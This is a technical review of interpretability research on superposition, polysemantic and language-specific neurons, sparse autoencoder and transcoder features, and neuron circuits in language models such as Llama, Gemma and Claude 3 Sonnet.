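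The exponential count applies only to storing features. An MLP layer must also compute new ones, and this imposes a tighter limit. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit for networks that must be able to compute any function in certain logical families, such as arbitrary lists of "both A and B" tests. At fixed depth and precision, the number of outputs can grow no faster than about $m^2/\log m$, where $m$ is the width. For a wide layer, this is still far more than $m$. A specialised network might exceed this limit, since the proof concerns whole families of functions.

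### A dispute over computing with shared neurons

Researchers have disagreed about whether training produces networks that compute more functions than they have neurons. In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a test case, a network with 50 neurons that appeared to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse inputs. It had a lower loss than a network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest.

Bhagat and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different explanation for the network's advantage. The architecture effectively mixed a little of each input into the target outputs for the other inputs, and the network gained its advantage by fitting this mixture. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

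In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a version without the mixing. When trained on squared error, the network handled half of the 100 inputs and ignored the rest, but when trained on the fourth power of the error, it handled all of them about equally well. The fourth power favours this because it penalizes large errors more heavily. Two errors of 0.7 have nearly the same total square as one error of 1, but less than half the total fourth power.

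The resulting code resembles the six-script example. Each input uses 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 inputs. To test whether the network used this code, the researchers moved the activity pattern of one input onto the neurons of another. In every pair they tried, the network's largest output switched to the second input. The outputs were about 81% of the correct value on average, so the network covered more inputs but with less accuracy.

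The dispute shows that shared neurons can compute, but also that training doesn't always produce such a solution when one exists. Language models are trained on the logarithm of a probability, which neither experiment used. Sharing did emerge with squared error in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* and in the absolute-value networks, so the task evidently matters as well as the loss. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites what may be related evidence from large language models, a study by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that disturbed the models' activations and found signs of error correction specific to individual features. Such correction would keep interference from building up in a network that computes in superposition over many layers.

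### Do the toy models describe real ones?

Most of these toy experiments use independent features, but real features are often correlated. Elhage and colleagues found that correlations affect which features share dimensions. Features that often occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions when there was room, and similar directions when there wasn't. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposing directions. This last result supports the explanation for languages, because it means that training can take advantage of features not occurring together.

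In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with real text. Their features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as "the". Each input recorded which of these words appeared in a passage, and the network had the same form as the original toy model.

They found that interference between correlated features can help. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so when their directions overlap, the presence of one word is evidence for the other. The directions for the months formed a circle, and those for words with related meanings formed clusters. Clustering was strongest when the network had few dimensions or when training penalized large weights. In a smaller experiment with 12 features correlated in a cycle, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than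 six dimensions, and in pairs pointing in opposite directions when it had six to ten.

So the standard account, in which all interference is noise to be filtered out, is incomplete. But these findings mostly explain why related concepts overlap. They don't explain why a neuron responds to both HTTP requests and Korean text, and the standard account still seems better for such mixtures. Prieto and colleagues also used a linear hidden layer, so their results concern directions and can't show how concepts are distributed across neurons.

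Real features also share outputs, whereas each feature in the toy model has its own. Russian and Korean text both contain spaces, full stops and digits. If the two languages share a neuron that promotes these tokens, the overlap is useful, and the neuron might reasonably be said to represent something they have in common. Superposition predicts that the neuron will also promote tokens that suit only one of the two languages.

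The more serious doubt is that nobody has directly observed superposition in a language model. To observe it, researchers would have to know the model's features and show that they outnumber its dimensions. A dictionary with 4,096 entries doesn't establish that the model has 4,096 features, because researchers chose the dictionary's size and one feature may be split among several entries. Elhage and colleagues said their best validation was that the toy model's predictions matched what researchers had seen in polysemantic neurons.

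There is a good indirect argument that features outnumber neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models know about people who appear in fewer than one in a million tokens. If a model has a feature for each such person, and for every other equally obscure subject, a few hundred or even a few hundred thousand neurons won't be enough. But the argument assumes that knowing about a person requires a separate feature, and a model could also represent people through combinations of reusable properties.

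Shi and colleagues review two tests that go further. A 2025 theory by Yizhou Liu and colleagues predicts that under strong superposition, the loss caused by interference is proportional to $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. In openly available language models, the fitted exponent was 0.91, close to the predicted 1. But the theory treats tokens as the features and covers only the final step that produces the logits, so it provides little evidence about MLP neurons.

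Kong and colleagues (2026) ran the other test, which changes the number of neurons directly. They split each neuron into several with fewer connections, keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. On tasks built from logical rules, this reduced polysemanticity and improved accuracy, especially where the original neurons had the most features to represent. A shortage of neurons was therefore part of the problem in those small networks, as superposition implies.

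Shi and colleagues conclude that no one has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained language model is due to superposition rather than to rotated features or noise in training. Even the interference visible in the Arabic script feature's logit weights is ambiguous, because the activity of the 512 neurons passes through 128 numbers before it reaches a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. A feature with a neuron to itself would therefore also slightly change the scores of unrelated tokens.

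## Languages and scripts in larger models

The one-layer model might lack a neuron for Arabic because it has only 512 neurons. Larger models have thousands or millions, and researchers have found many that each respond mainly to one language. How much language information is visible in single neurons depends on which texts the researchers compared and whether they measured a language or only its script.

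### Early reports of French and German neurons

Gurnee and colleagues expected the language of a text to be one of the features most likely to have its own neuron, because language matters for nearly every token in a passage and interference would be harmful. They found a neuron for French in Pythia-70M, a model with about 12,000 neurons. They recorded its activation on every token to rule out a narrower concept, such as French nouns. The neuron was also active on French names in text that wasn't in French, so it seems to represent something a little broader than the French language.

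They considered the neuron monosemantic but stressed how hard this is to prove. A proof would require defining what counts as French and then searching billions of tokens for exceptions. To catch rare exceptions, they recommended taking kinds of text that should contain little French and reading the examples that activate the neuron most strongly.

In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied a German neuron in the same model. Using equal amounts of German and English text from the European Parliament, they found that the neuron alone could distinguish the two languages with an F1 score of 0.97. When they fixed it at its average value on English text, the model's loss on German rose by over 10%. The neuron directly raises the scores of common German tokens. It also enables later neurons, which complete common German sequences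 only when the German neuron is active. Quirke and colleagues speculate that this reduces interference by keeping the later neurons from responding to unrelated text.

The balanced comparison makes the neuron look more selective than it would in ordinary text. Suppose it activates on 97% of German tokens and 3% of English ones, which would give an F1 score of 0.97 in the balanced comparison. If only 1% of tokens were German, about three-quarters of the tokens that activate it would be English. The comparison also included no Dutch, French or computer code, so it can't show whether the neuron responds to those.

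A neuron can also detect German well without the model depending on it. At some point during training, 229 neurons reached an F1 score of at least 0.85, but ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss. Larger models have language-related neurons too, such as one that Arora and colleagues describe as responding to French connectors. But a single neuron contributes much less in these models, and later studies have looked for sets of neurons.

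### Language activation probability entropy

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a way to find such sets, called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). It measures how evenly a neuron's activity is spread across several languages. For each language $k$, they estimate $p_k$, the probability that the neuron is active on a token of that language. A neuron counts as active whenever its value after the nonlinearity is above zero. They then divide each probability by the sum of all of them and compute the entropy of the result:

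$$p'_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p'_k \ln p'_k .$$

The score is zero for a neuron that is active in only one language. It is highest for a neuron that is equally active in all of them. Four invented neurons show how it works:

| Neuron | Arabic | English | French | Russian | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 0.82 |
| B | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 1.39 |
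| C | 60% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0.69 |
| D | 0.6% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.82 |

For neuron A, the probabilities add up to 0.8, so the normalized values are 0.75, 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0.125. Neuron C has the lowest score even though it can't distinguish Arabic from Russian, so a "language-specific" neuron may be specific to two languages. Neuron D has the same score as A because normalization removes differences in overall activity.

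To exclude neurons like D, Tang and colleagues require a neuron to be active often enough in at least one language. Their threshold is the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, a neuron must therefore be active on more than 51.5% of a language's tokens. They then select the neurons with the lowest scores among those that pass, up to 1% of all neurons in the model. The 1% is a convention, and *Language Arithmetics* (2025) tries values up to 5%.

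Frequent activity in a language is not enough to identify neurons specific to it. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) uses a baseline that selects neurons active throughout every sentence of a language, and the resulting sets are large and overlap across languages.

LAPE gives every language equal weight, however rare it is in real text, so it can pick out a neuron like A even when Arabic is too rare to stand out among the neuron's examples. This only helps with languages that the researchers included.

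### Changing the output language

Tang and colleagues applied LAPE to several models, using 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text for each language. For LLaMA-2-70B, they compared English, Simplified Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. They selected about 23,000 of the model's 2.29 million neurons. The 1% rule sets this total, so it isn't an estimate of how many language neurons the model has.

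Each language other than English has between about 5,000 and 6,200 of the selected neurons, while English has only 836. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model's dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. The counts for the seven languages add up to about 34,500, so many neurons must belong to more than one language. Chinese and Japanese share about a quarter of their neurons, probably because they have some characters in common.

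Most of these neurons are near the beginning or end of the network. The second layer has about 7,000 and each of the last four has over 1,000, but layers 5 to 47 have only about 100 each. Tang and colleagues think that the early layers convert different languages into a shared representation and that the last layers convert it back into the vocabulary of a particular language. As this account predicts, sentences with the same meaning in different languages had more similar representations in the middle of the network than at either end.

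To see whether the model uses these neurons, the researchers set them to zero and asked it questions in six languages. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. Deactivating the Chinese neurons lowered the average rating for Chinese from 4.30 to 2.46, whereas deactivating random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. The effects were less specific for related languages. The average rating for French fell from 4.19 to 2.50 without the French neurons, and to 2.57 without the Spanish ones.

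In one example, the researchers deactivated the model's neurons for Simplified Chinese and then asked it a question in Simplified Chinese. The model answered partly in English and partly in Chinese written in Traditional characters.

The researchers could also make the model more likely to answer in a particular language by raising that language's neurons to their average values on text in that language. This increased the share of answers in the right language from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese. When they deactivated the Spanish neurons and activated the Chinese ones, the model answered a Spanish question mostly in Chinese.

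These interventions are good evidence that the sets of neurons help control the output language. They provide less evidence about individual neurons, because each intervention changes many at once. A polysemantic neuron could belong to the French set and also represent something else.

### Activity outside the languages compared

A neuron that responds to only one of seven languages might still be active on code, names or formulas. Suppose neuron A is also active on 60% of tokens in Python code. Its score for the four languages stays at 0.82 because the calculation doesn't include Python. If we add Python as a fifth language, the score rises to 1.15, and the neuron seems equally associated with Arabic and Python.

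Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on which languages are present. Their Wikipedia samples include some names and formulas, which they didn't test separately. They also excluded mathematics and coding questions to keep the focus on language.

In the closest test of code, *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to English and 11 programming languages in two Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Removing the neurons they found for English had little effect on the models' predictions of code, so a neuron can be selective for a human language over code. C# and Java resemble several of the other programming languages, and it was hard to find neurons for either that could be removed without affecting the others.

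English was the only human language in that comparison, and the paper warns that LAPE depends heavily on its thresholds. Neither study therefore shows whether a neuron selected for French or Chinese is inactive on code, names or formulas. The French neuron in Pythia-70M shows that names can matter. A direct test would include code, lists of names and formulas in the comparison, then measure each selected neuron's activity on them.

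These findings weaken the argument against analysing neurons one at a time. The argument's second premise, that no single neuron matches the concept, seems to be false for a few languages in small models and is at least doubtful for some in larger ones. LAPE also examines neurons one at a time, so the analyst can miss a concept because labelled text is lacking, rather than because the method looks at single neurons. But the Arabic example remains untested in these larger models, because none of the seven languages Tang and colleagues studied uses Arabic script.

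### Language-specific features in sparse autoencoders

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) adapts LAPE to learned features and calls the result SAE-LAPE. Learned features are active much less often than neurons, so the original activity threshold would exclude almost none of them. SAE-LAPE instead requires a feature to be active on more than 10% of tokens and at least 98% of examples in one language. Its activation probability in every other language must be less than half its probability in that one.

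They applied these rules to 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B, using autoencoders that read the output of each MLP layer. Of about two million features, 540 passed, most of them in the middle and late layers. They also found 503 features shared by several languages. Those shared by nine or more were concentrated in the early and middle layers, which fits the idea that the model processes languages in a common form before producing text in one of them.

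Subtracting a language's features from the activations mainly harmed the model's predictions for that language. Subtracting language-specific neurons had weaker effects that spread more to other languages. Adding the features often changed the output language, even when the model started from an empty prompt. When the model wrote code, the comments could change language while the programming syntax stayed in English. Stronger interventions changed the language more often but made more of the text incoherent.

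The researchers then used the features to identify the language of a text. They counted how often each language's features were active and chose the language with the highest total. In Llama, this method was slightly less accurate than fastText, a standard text classifier, and it performed poorly with neurons instead of features. In two Gemma 2 models, both features and neurons were broadly comparable to fastText overall but weaker on some languages.

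Llama's neurons may have done poorly partly because of how the researchers selected them. A neuron could count towards several languages, while a feature had to be specific to one. Neurons chosen by the stricter rule might have done better. Counting also favours languages with more units, as Andrylie and colleagues note for features.

Some of these features also respond to other languages. One of the Turkish features is active on verb endings in Romance languages, and one of the Japanese features is strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words. The descriptions of the features can also be misleading. Andrylie and colleagues describe one Thai feature as responding to the word "Thailand", but they selected only features that were active on at least 98% of the examples in some language. The description came from the feature's strongest activations, so it probably covers only a small part of what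 the feature responds to.

### Separating script, language and meaning

A unit that responds to Hindi could be detecting the Devanagari script, the Hindi language or the meaning of a particular sentence. If it detects the script, it should also respond to Marathi, which is also written in Devanagari. If it detects the language, it should respond to Hindi in any script but not to Marathi. If it detects meaning, it should respond to a sentence about rain whether the sentence is in Hindi, Marathi or English. By this test, the Arabic feature in the one-layer model detects the Arabic script.

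LAPE alone can't always distinguish these possibilities. French, Spanish and Indonesian all use Latin letters, so a neuron that is active on only one of them must be responding to something other than the script, perhaps that language's common words. But a neuron for Chinese could be detecting either the language or its characters.

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tried to separate script from language by romanizing text (converting it to Latin letters). They studied two Llama and two Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using text in Hindi, Urdu, Russian, Chinese and several other languages. For both the original and the romanized text, they used LAPE to select language-specific neurons and SAE-LAPE to select language-specific learned features.

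The Jaccard similarity of the two selections, which is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was typically below 0.3 for languages not already in Latin script. This held for both neurons and learned features. The units for romanized text also had almost no overlap with those for English, so the models weren't just treating romanized text as English. Even removing accents and other marks from the romanized text led to largely different units.

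Verma and colleagues call the sets for the two scripts nearly disjoint, which is a little strong, since two sets of the same size with a Jaccard similarity of 0.3 share about 46% of their members. The low overlap is still striking, because the sentences had the same words in both scripts. Tokenization alone doesn't seem to explain it, since the overlap remained low in the middle layers. The larger models could also translate romanized text reasonably well, so a failure to understand that text can't be the only cause.

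Shuffling the words in each sentence had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Thai and Korean, the units for the original and shuffled text often had a similarity above 0.7. Some languages in Latin script had lower similarity for learned features, though not for neurons. Most language-specific units therefore seem to depend more on characters and common words than on grammar.

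The shuffling result also suggests that the low overlap after romanization isn't just noise in the selection, but the selection procedure could still exaggerate the effect. Verma and colleagues ran it separately on each version of the text, and LAPE scores depend on the other languages in the comparison. Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of Hindi tokens in either script, but is rarely active on Bengali in its own script and often active on romanized Bengali. LAPE could select it for the original Hindi and reject it for romanized Hindi, although its response to Hindi hasn't changed. A better test would select units once and measure them on both versions.

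An intervention in Llama-3.2-1B gives some causal evidence that script-specific units can strongly influence the language a model produces. When researchers set the neurons that LAPE had selected only for Hindi in its original script to their average values on English text, the model switched to fluent English. Doing the same with neurons selected in both scripts changed the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a text, by only about 5%.

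### Serbian in two scripts

Romanization changes more than the script. Training data rarely contains Hindi in the form that a transliteration program produces, so unfamiliarity could explain some of the difference. Romanizing Chinese also loses information, because many characters with different meanings have the same pronunciation.

Serbian speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and a fixed mapping converts one to the other without losing information. Karne (2026) used this in *One Language, Two Scripts* to compare learned features across the two scripts in Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The same sentence in the two scripts activated feature sets with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences. The similarity across scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

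That study used only 30 groups of sentences. Karne's larger study, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), used 300 sentences and added Russian, which also uses Cyrillic. Native speakers checked the paraphrases. The main results, for the 27-billion-parameter model, were as follows:

| Texts compared | What differs | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | Script | 0.73 |
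| An English sentence and its paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |

Changing the script had the smallest effect, and changing the language had a larger one. The English and Russian sentences in the last row share only their meaning, yet their similarity was three times the 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Some features therefore seem to represent meaning across languages and scripts. The results followed the same order in smaller Gemma models.

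Both studies recorded features only at the last token of each sentence. If that token is a full stop, it is the same in both scripts, which would increase the similarity. But unrelated sentences would usually share it too, so a shared full stop can't explain why the same sentence in two scripts had a much higher score.

These results may be compatible with those of Verma and colleagues because the two projects measured different things. Karne counted every feature active at the end of a sentence, while Verma and colleagues counted only units specific to a language. Suppose that a sentence activates 100 features, 20 of which depend on its script, and that changing the script replaces those 20 with another 20. The two full sets share 80 of 120 distinct features, a similarity of 0.67, even though the script-dependent features don't overlap. A model could therefore represent most of a sentence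 in the same way in both scripts and still have separate units for each script.

The Serbian studies also used only learned features, so they don't show whether any neuron responds to Serbian in both scripts. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* includes neurons, but it has the limitations of romanization. Applying LAPE to neurons on Serbian text would test neurons without those limitations.

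Even features that appear to represent meaning can depend on script. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose automatic labels described a topic or meaning. These features missed the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as in an English paraphrase. They also missed it up to 1.35 times as often in Serbian Cyrillic as in Serbian Latin, although the two versions differed only in their letters. Karne attributes this to differences in how often the model saw each language and script during training. The labels didn't mention these differences, so someone who relied on them would assume the features tracked the same meaning in every language and script.

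## How much neurons show in large models

Single neurons are more likely to show which language a text is in than to show most other concepts, because language affects the prediction of almost every token and most concepts matter far less often. When researchers compare neurons with learned features across all kinds of concepts, some conclude that neurons show very little, and others that neurons can show much of what learned features do. They disagree partly because they count different things. A few common concepts can account for most of a model's activity, so neurons can show most of that activity without showing most of the concepts.

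### Features and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison from the one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then offering to customers. They trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million learned features, on the residual stream halfway through the model.

The residual stream has no privileged basis, so its coordinates are not natural units. But every earlier MLP layer adds its output to the stream, so a feature learned there might simply reflect one neuron in one of those layers, which would make the autoencoder unnecessary. To test this, the researchers correlated a random subset of the features in the smallest dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of these features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. When the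 researchers read the examples for some of these best matches, they saw almost no resemblance in meaning between the feature and the neuron.

A correlation of 0.3 means that specificity times sensitivity is about 0.09, by the rough conversion used for the Arabic feature. If the neuron is active whenever the feature is, the feature is present on only 9% of the neuron's active tokens, and an analyst could easily overlook it. The same correlation would also fit a neuron that responds only to the concept and to just 9% of its occurrences, which would be easy to label. The lack of resemblance between the neuron's examples and the feature's is evidence against this second case, since a neuron that responds only to the same concept should have similar examples.

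A neuron can also be easy to interpret without matching any learned feature, so Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features by hand. They found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. They also gave 100 random neurons and 100 random features to Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, which wrote an explanation of each and used it to predict activity on new text. In a separate test, Opus rated how well the description of a neuron or feature fitted the text that activated it, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. Features scored significantly better than neurons in both tests, as they had in the 2023 ratings of the one-layer model.

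These tests favour units that are rarely active. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, so a feature in the smallest dictionary was active on less than 0.03% of tokens on average. A neuron in a large model usually has a small nonzero value on far more tokens. Neurons may therefore be hard to describe in large part because of weak activity that contributes little to the model's predictions.

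### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues started instead with a behaviour and looked for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could account for it. Their main example was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, about 459,000 in total. After "The parents", the model should score "are" above "is", and after "The parent" it should do the reverse. Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to choose each circuit and 40 others to test it.

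They measured the model's preference $m$ as the score of the correct verb minus the score of the incorrect one. To test a circuit, they fixed every unit outside it at its average value and calculated how much of the preference remained:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})} .$$

Here $m(\text{nothing})$ is the preference when all the units are at their averages. If the preference for the correct verb is 4 for the whole model, 0 with all the units at their averages, and 3.6 for the circuit alone, the faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but fixes the circuit's units at their averages and lets the rest of the model run normally. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can produce the preference.

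Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs. Arora and colleagues think this is because the neurons, unlike the output coordinates, form a privileged basis. Each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B can write to all 4,096 output coordinates, so preserving one neuron's effect could require keeping thousands of coordinates. The researchers found a similar reduction in two Gemma 2 models.

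The size of a circuit also depends on how well researchers can guess which units matter, because they can't test every possible set. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's value in small steps from its value on one sentence of a pair to its value on the other, and averages the estimated effect on the preference. It is slow and can be noisy in deep models. With this method, circuits made of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

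Arora and colleagues closed the gap with a method called RelP. It replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that give the same values on the sentence being analysed, then calculates all the scores in a single backward pass. They used the linear version only to choose the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits in the original model. About 200 neurons, or 0.04% of those in the model, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

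High faithfulness alone would be weaker evidence. Fixing hundreds of thousands of units at their averages puts the model in a state that no real text produces, and the remaining neurons might behave differently there. The completeness test is a useful check because it removes only the circuit and leaves nearly all of the model running as usual. The preference still disappeared, so the model seems to depend on these neurons.

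### Why the neurons in a small circuit can be polysemantic

The six-script code shows how a polysemantic neuron can have one clear function in a circuit. Neuron 1 responds to Arabic, Cyrillic and Tamil, so it can't identify Arabic in general. But if a test contains only Arabic and Hebrew texts, neuron 1 alone distinguishes them perfectly, because there is no Cyrillic or Tamil to activate it.

Agreement sentences are similarly narrow. A neuron that responded to both plural nouns and Korean text would act as a plural detector on these sentences, because none contains Korean. Comparing the sentences in pairs narrows the test further. Whatever "The parents" and "The parent" have in common affects the neuron equally, so only the difference in number contributes to its score.

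The neurons in a larger, 500-unit circuit for one type of sentence show this variety. One in layer 17 is active on plural nouns in several languages, which is close to what an analyst would hope to find. Another, in layer 30, has strong positive values on the English pronoun "it" and strong negative values on various Russian nouns and pronouns. A neuron in layer 19 has negative values on plural subjects in English and, less cleanly, positive values on Spanish and Portuguese plural forms of the verb "to be able to". Automatic descriptions of other neurons mention chemical production and the word "Times", which have no obvious connection with agreement. An analyst would probably not have chosen these neurons from their descriptions alone, but they are easy to find by starting from the task.

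Arora and colleagues also traced how a chat-trained version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted those into six groups. The Dallas group has two neurons: one responds primarily to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. Nobody reading the examples for these neurons would label either one "Dallas", but changing the values of both together changed the model's answer.

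The same was true of four of the other five groups. When the researchers suppressed the group for Texas, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. They also found a case that favours single neurons. Changing just one neuron in layer 23, described as responding to "is" in statements about state capitals, could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

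But finding the neurons responsible for a behaviour is easier than explaining what each contributes. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better ways to group neurons and describe them automatically. In the Dallas example, they interpreted 23 neurons, less than a tenth of those their method selected. The connections are even harder to interpret. In the agreement task, the researchers needed about 100,000 of them to reach a faithfulness of more than 80%.

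### Learned features that match one neuron

If circuits of neurons can be as small as circuits of learned features, the neurons and features may overlap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) looked for this overlap in 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

They were also responding to a result by Ye and colleagues, who in 2025 had discarded the weak activations of neurons and treated the remaining ones like the units of a sparse autoencoder. On standard benchmarks, these thresholded neurons could match learned dictionaries. Ye and colleagues made a slightly weaker claim in their title, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. (A key-value memory is an MLP layer described in different terms, with each neuron's input weights as a key and its output weights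 as a value.)

The MLP layers in these models are gated, which means that a neuron's value is a product of two quantities:

$$a_i = \sigma(g_i)\,u_i .$$

Both $g_i$ and $u_i$ are weighted sums of the layer's input, and $\sigma$ is a smooth function that roughly preserves large positive values and maps large negative ones close to zero. A strong activation therefore usually requires a large positive $g_i$, but $u_i$ can have either sign. If the weights are $w_g$ and $w_u$, the neuron has strong positive values mainly for inputs along $w_g + w_u$ and strong negative values mainly for inputs along $w_g - w_u$. In the models Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, these two directions are nearly perpendicular, so a neuron's positive and negative activations can correspond to unrelated things.

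They count a neuron's positive and negative sides as separate units. The neuron in the agreement circuit that has positive values on "it" and negative values on Russian words then counts as two fairly clear units instead of one puzzling mixture. The rest of the model can distinguish the two responses by the sign of the value.

Ignoring the sign of a neuron's activation could also hide a match in a correlation. Suppose the positive side of a neuron follows a rare feature exactly, and the negative side responds equally often to something else. The correlation between the neuron and the feature would be about 0.71 instead of 1. Even if the neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet are gated, that drop is too small to explain why most of the best correlations in that model were below 0.3. To lower a correlation that far, the negative side would have to be active about ten times as often as the positive side.

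A transcoder feature also has an input direction, which determines when it is active, and an output direction, which determines what it adds. Shabalin and Piotrowski call it a neuron feature if both directions closely match those of the same neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. Such matches are extremely unlikely to arise by chance. In a space with 2,560 dimensions, as in Gemma 3 4B, the closest of 20,480 random directions to a given direction would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.08.

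Neuron features are a minority of the learned features but are much more active than the rest. The following figures come from a layer two-thirds of the way through each Gemma 3 model:

| Model | Neuron features as a share of the dictionary | Their share of all feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

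Perhaps the share of the dictionary rises because the larger models have more neurons, while the dictionaries in the table all have about 262,000 features.

Averages over many layers are lower. Using a stricter threshold, Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated the share of activations that came from neuron features in each half of every model. In the later half, this share was above 50% for seven of the 13 transcoders, and the lowest was 14%. In the earlier half, it ranged from 10% to 46%. Two transcoders had a larger share in the earlier half than in the later one. The general rise towards later layers is clearer in circuits. Neuron features made up at most 33% of the units in the first third of the layers. In the last third, they made up at least 40% for every transcoder tested except one, which had about 38%. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neurons in early layers may be more polysemantic,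 in which case a transcoder would gain less by copying them.

These results are compatible with the low correlations in Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues sampled features, so a feature active once in 10,000 tokens counted as much as one active once in 100. In Gemma 3 4B, over 90% of dictionary features also have no matching neuron, although neuron features produce most of the activity. The studies used different kinds of dictionary and different tests for a match, so their percentages are not directly comparable. But both studies' results are consistent with common features often having a dedicated neuron and rare ones usually lacking one.

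The Gemma figures also allow a rough estimate of how common a concept must be to have its own neuron. About 47 features are active on each token in the layer from the table, so the average neuron feature must be active on about 0.13% of tokens, and the average of the other features that are ever active on about 0.01%. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the one-layer model's training text, so a concept that common might well have its own neuron in a model of Gemma's size. The concepts most likely to be hidden would be about ten times rarer.

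Two detailed cases support the view that neurons are real units of computation. In layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski examined eight transcoder features that are most active at a particular distance along a line of text, which helps the model predict line breaks. Seven of them followed the activity of a single neuron. In the other case, Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's accuracy from 94% to 24%. In a transcoder for the same layer, 87 features wrote to the same part of the output, and removing them reduced the accuracy to 31%.

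Of those 87 features, 63 were closely aligned with the addition neurons and 24 were less so. Removing only the 63 reduced accuracy to 75%, and removing only the 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski interpret the 24 as artifacts of incomplete training. But removing both groups reduced accuracy much further than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 may provide a backup that matters only when the 63 are missing.

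### Clean at the top, mixed below

A neuron feature in a transcoder reproduces only part of its neuron's activity. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features were typically active about a third as often as the neurons they matched.

Shabalin and Piotrowski used a sorting test to compare how readable neurons and learned features are. They gave a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then asked it which unit an additional excerpt belonged to. This is easier when a unit's excerpts have something clear in common than when they are a mixture.

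Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the researchers sampled from each unit's whole range of recorded activations. The result for the strongest activations calls for some caution, because random directions in BERT also had readable top examples.

Better evidence for the strong activations is how much of the model's behaviour they preserve. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only a few dozen of the most active neurons in each layer and set the others to zero. This badly damaged Gemma 3 4B's predictions, but after they trained a linear correction to each layer's output, the predictions were closer to the original model's than those made with transcoders. The transcoders still reconstructed the layers' outputs more accurately, which suggests that some of what they reconstruct has little effect on the predictions.

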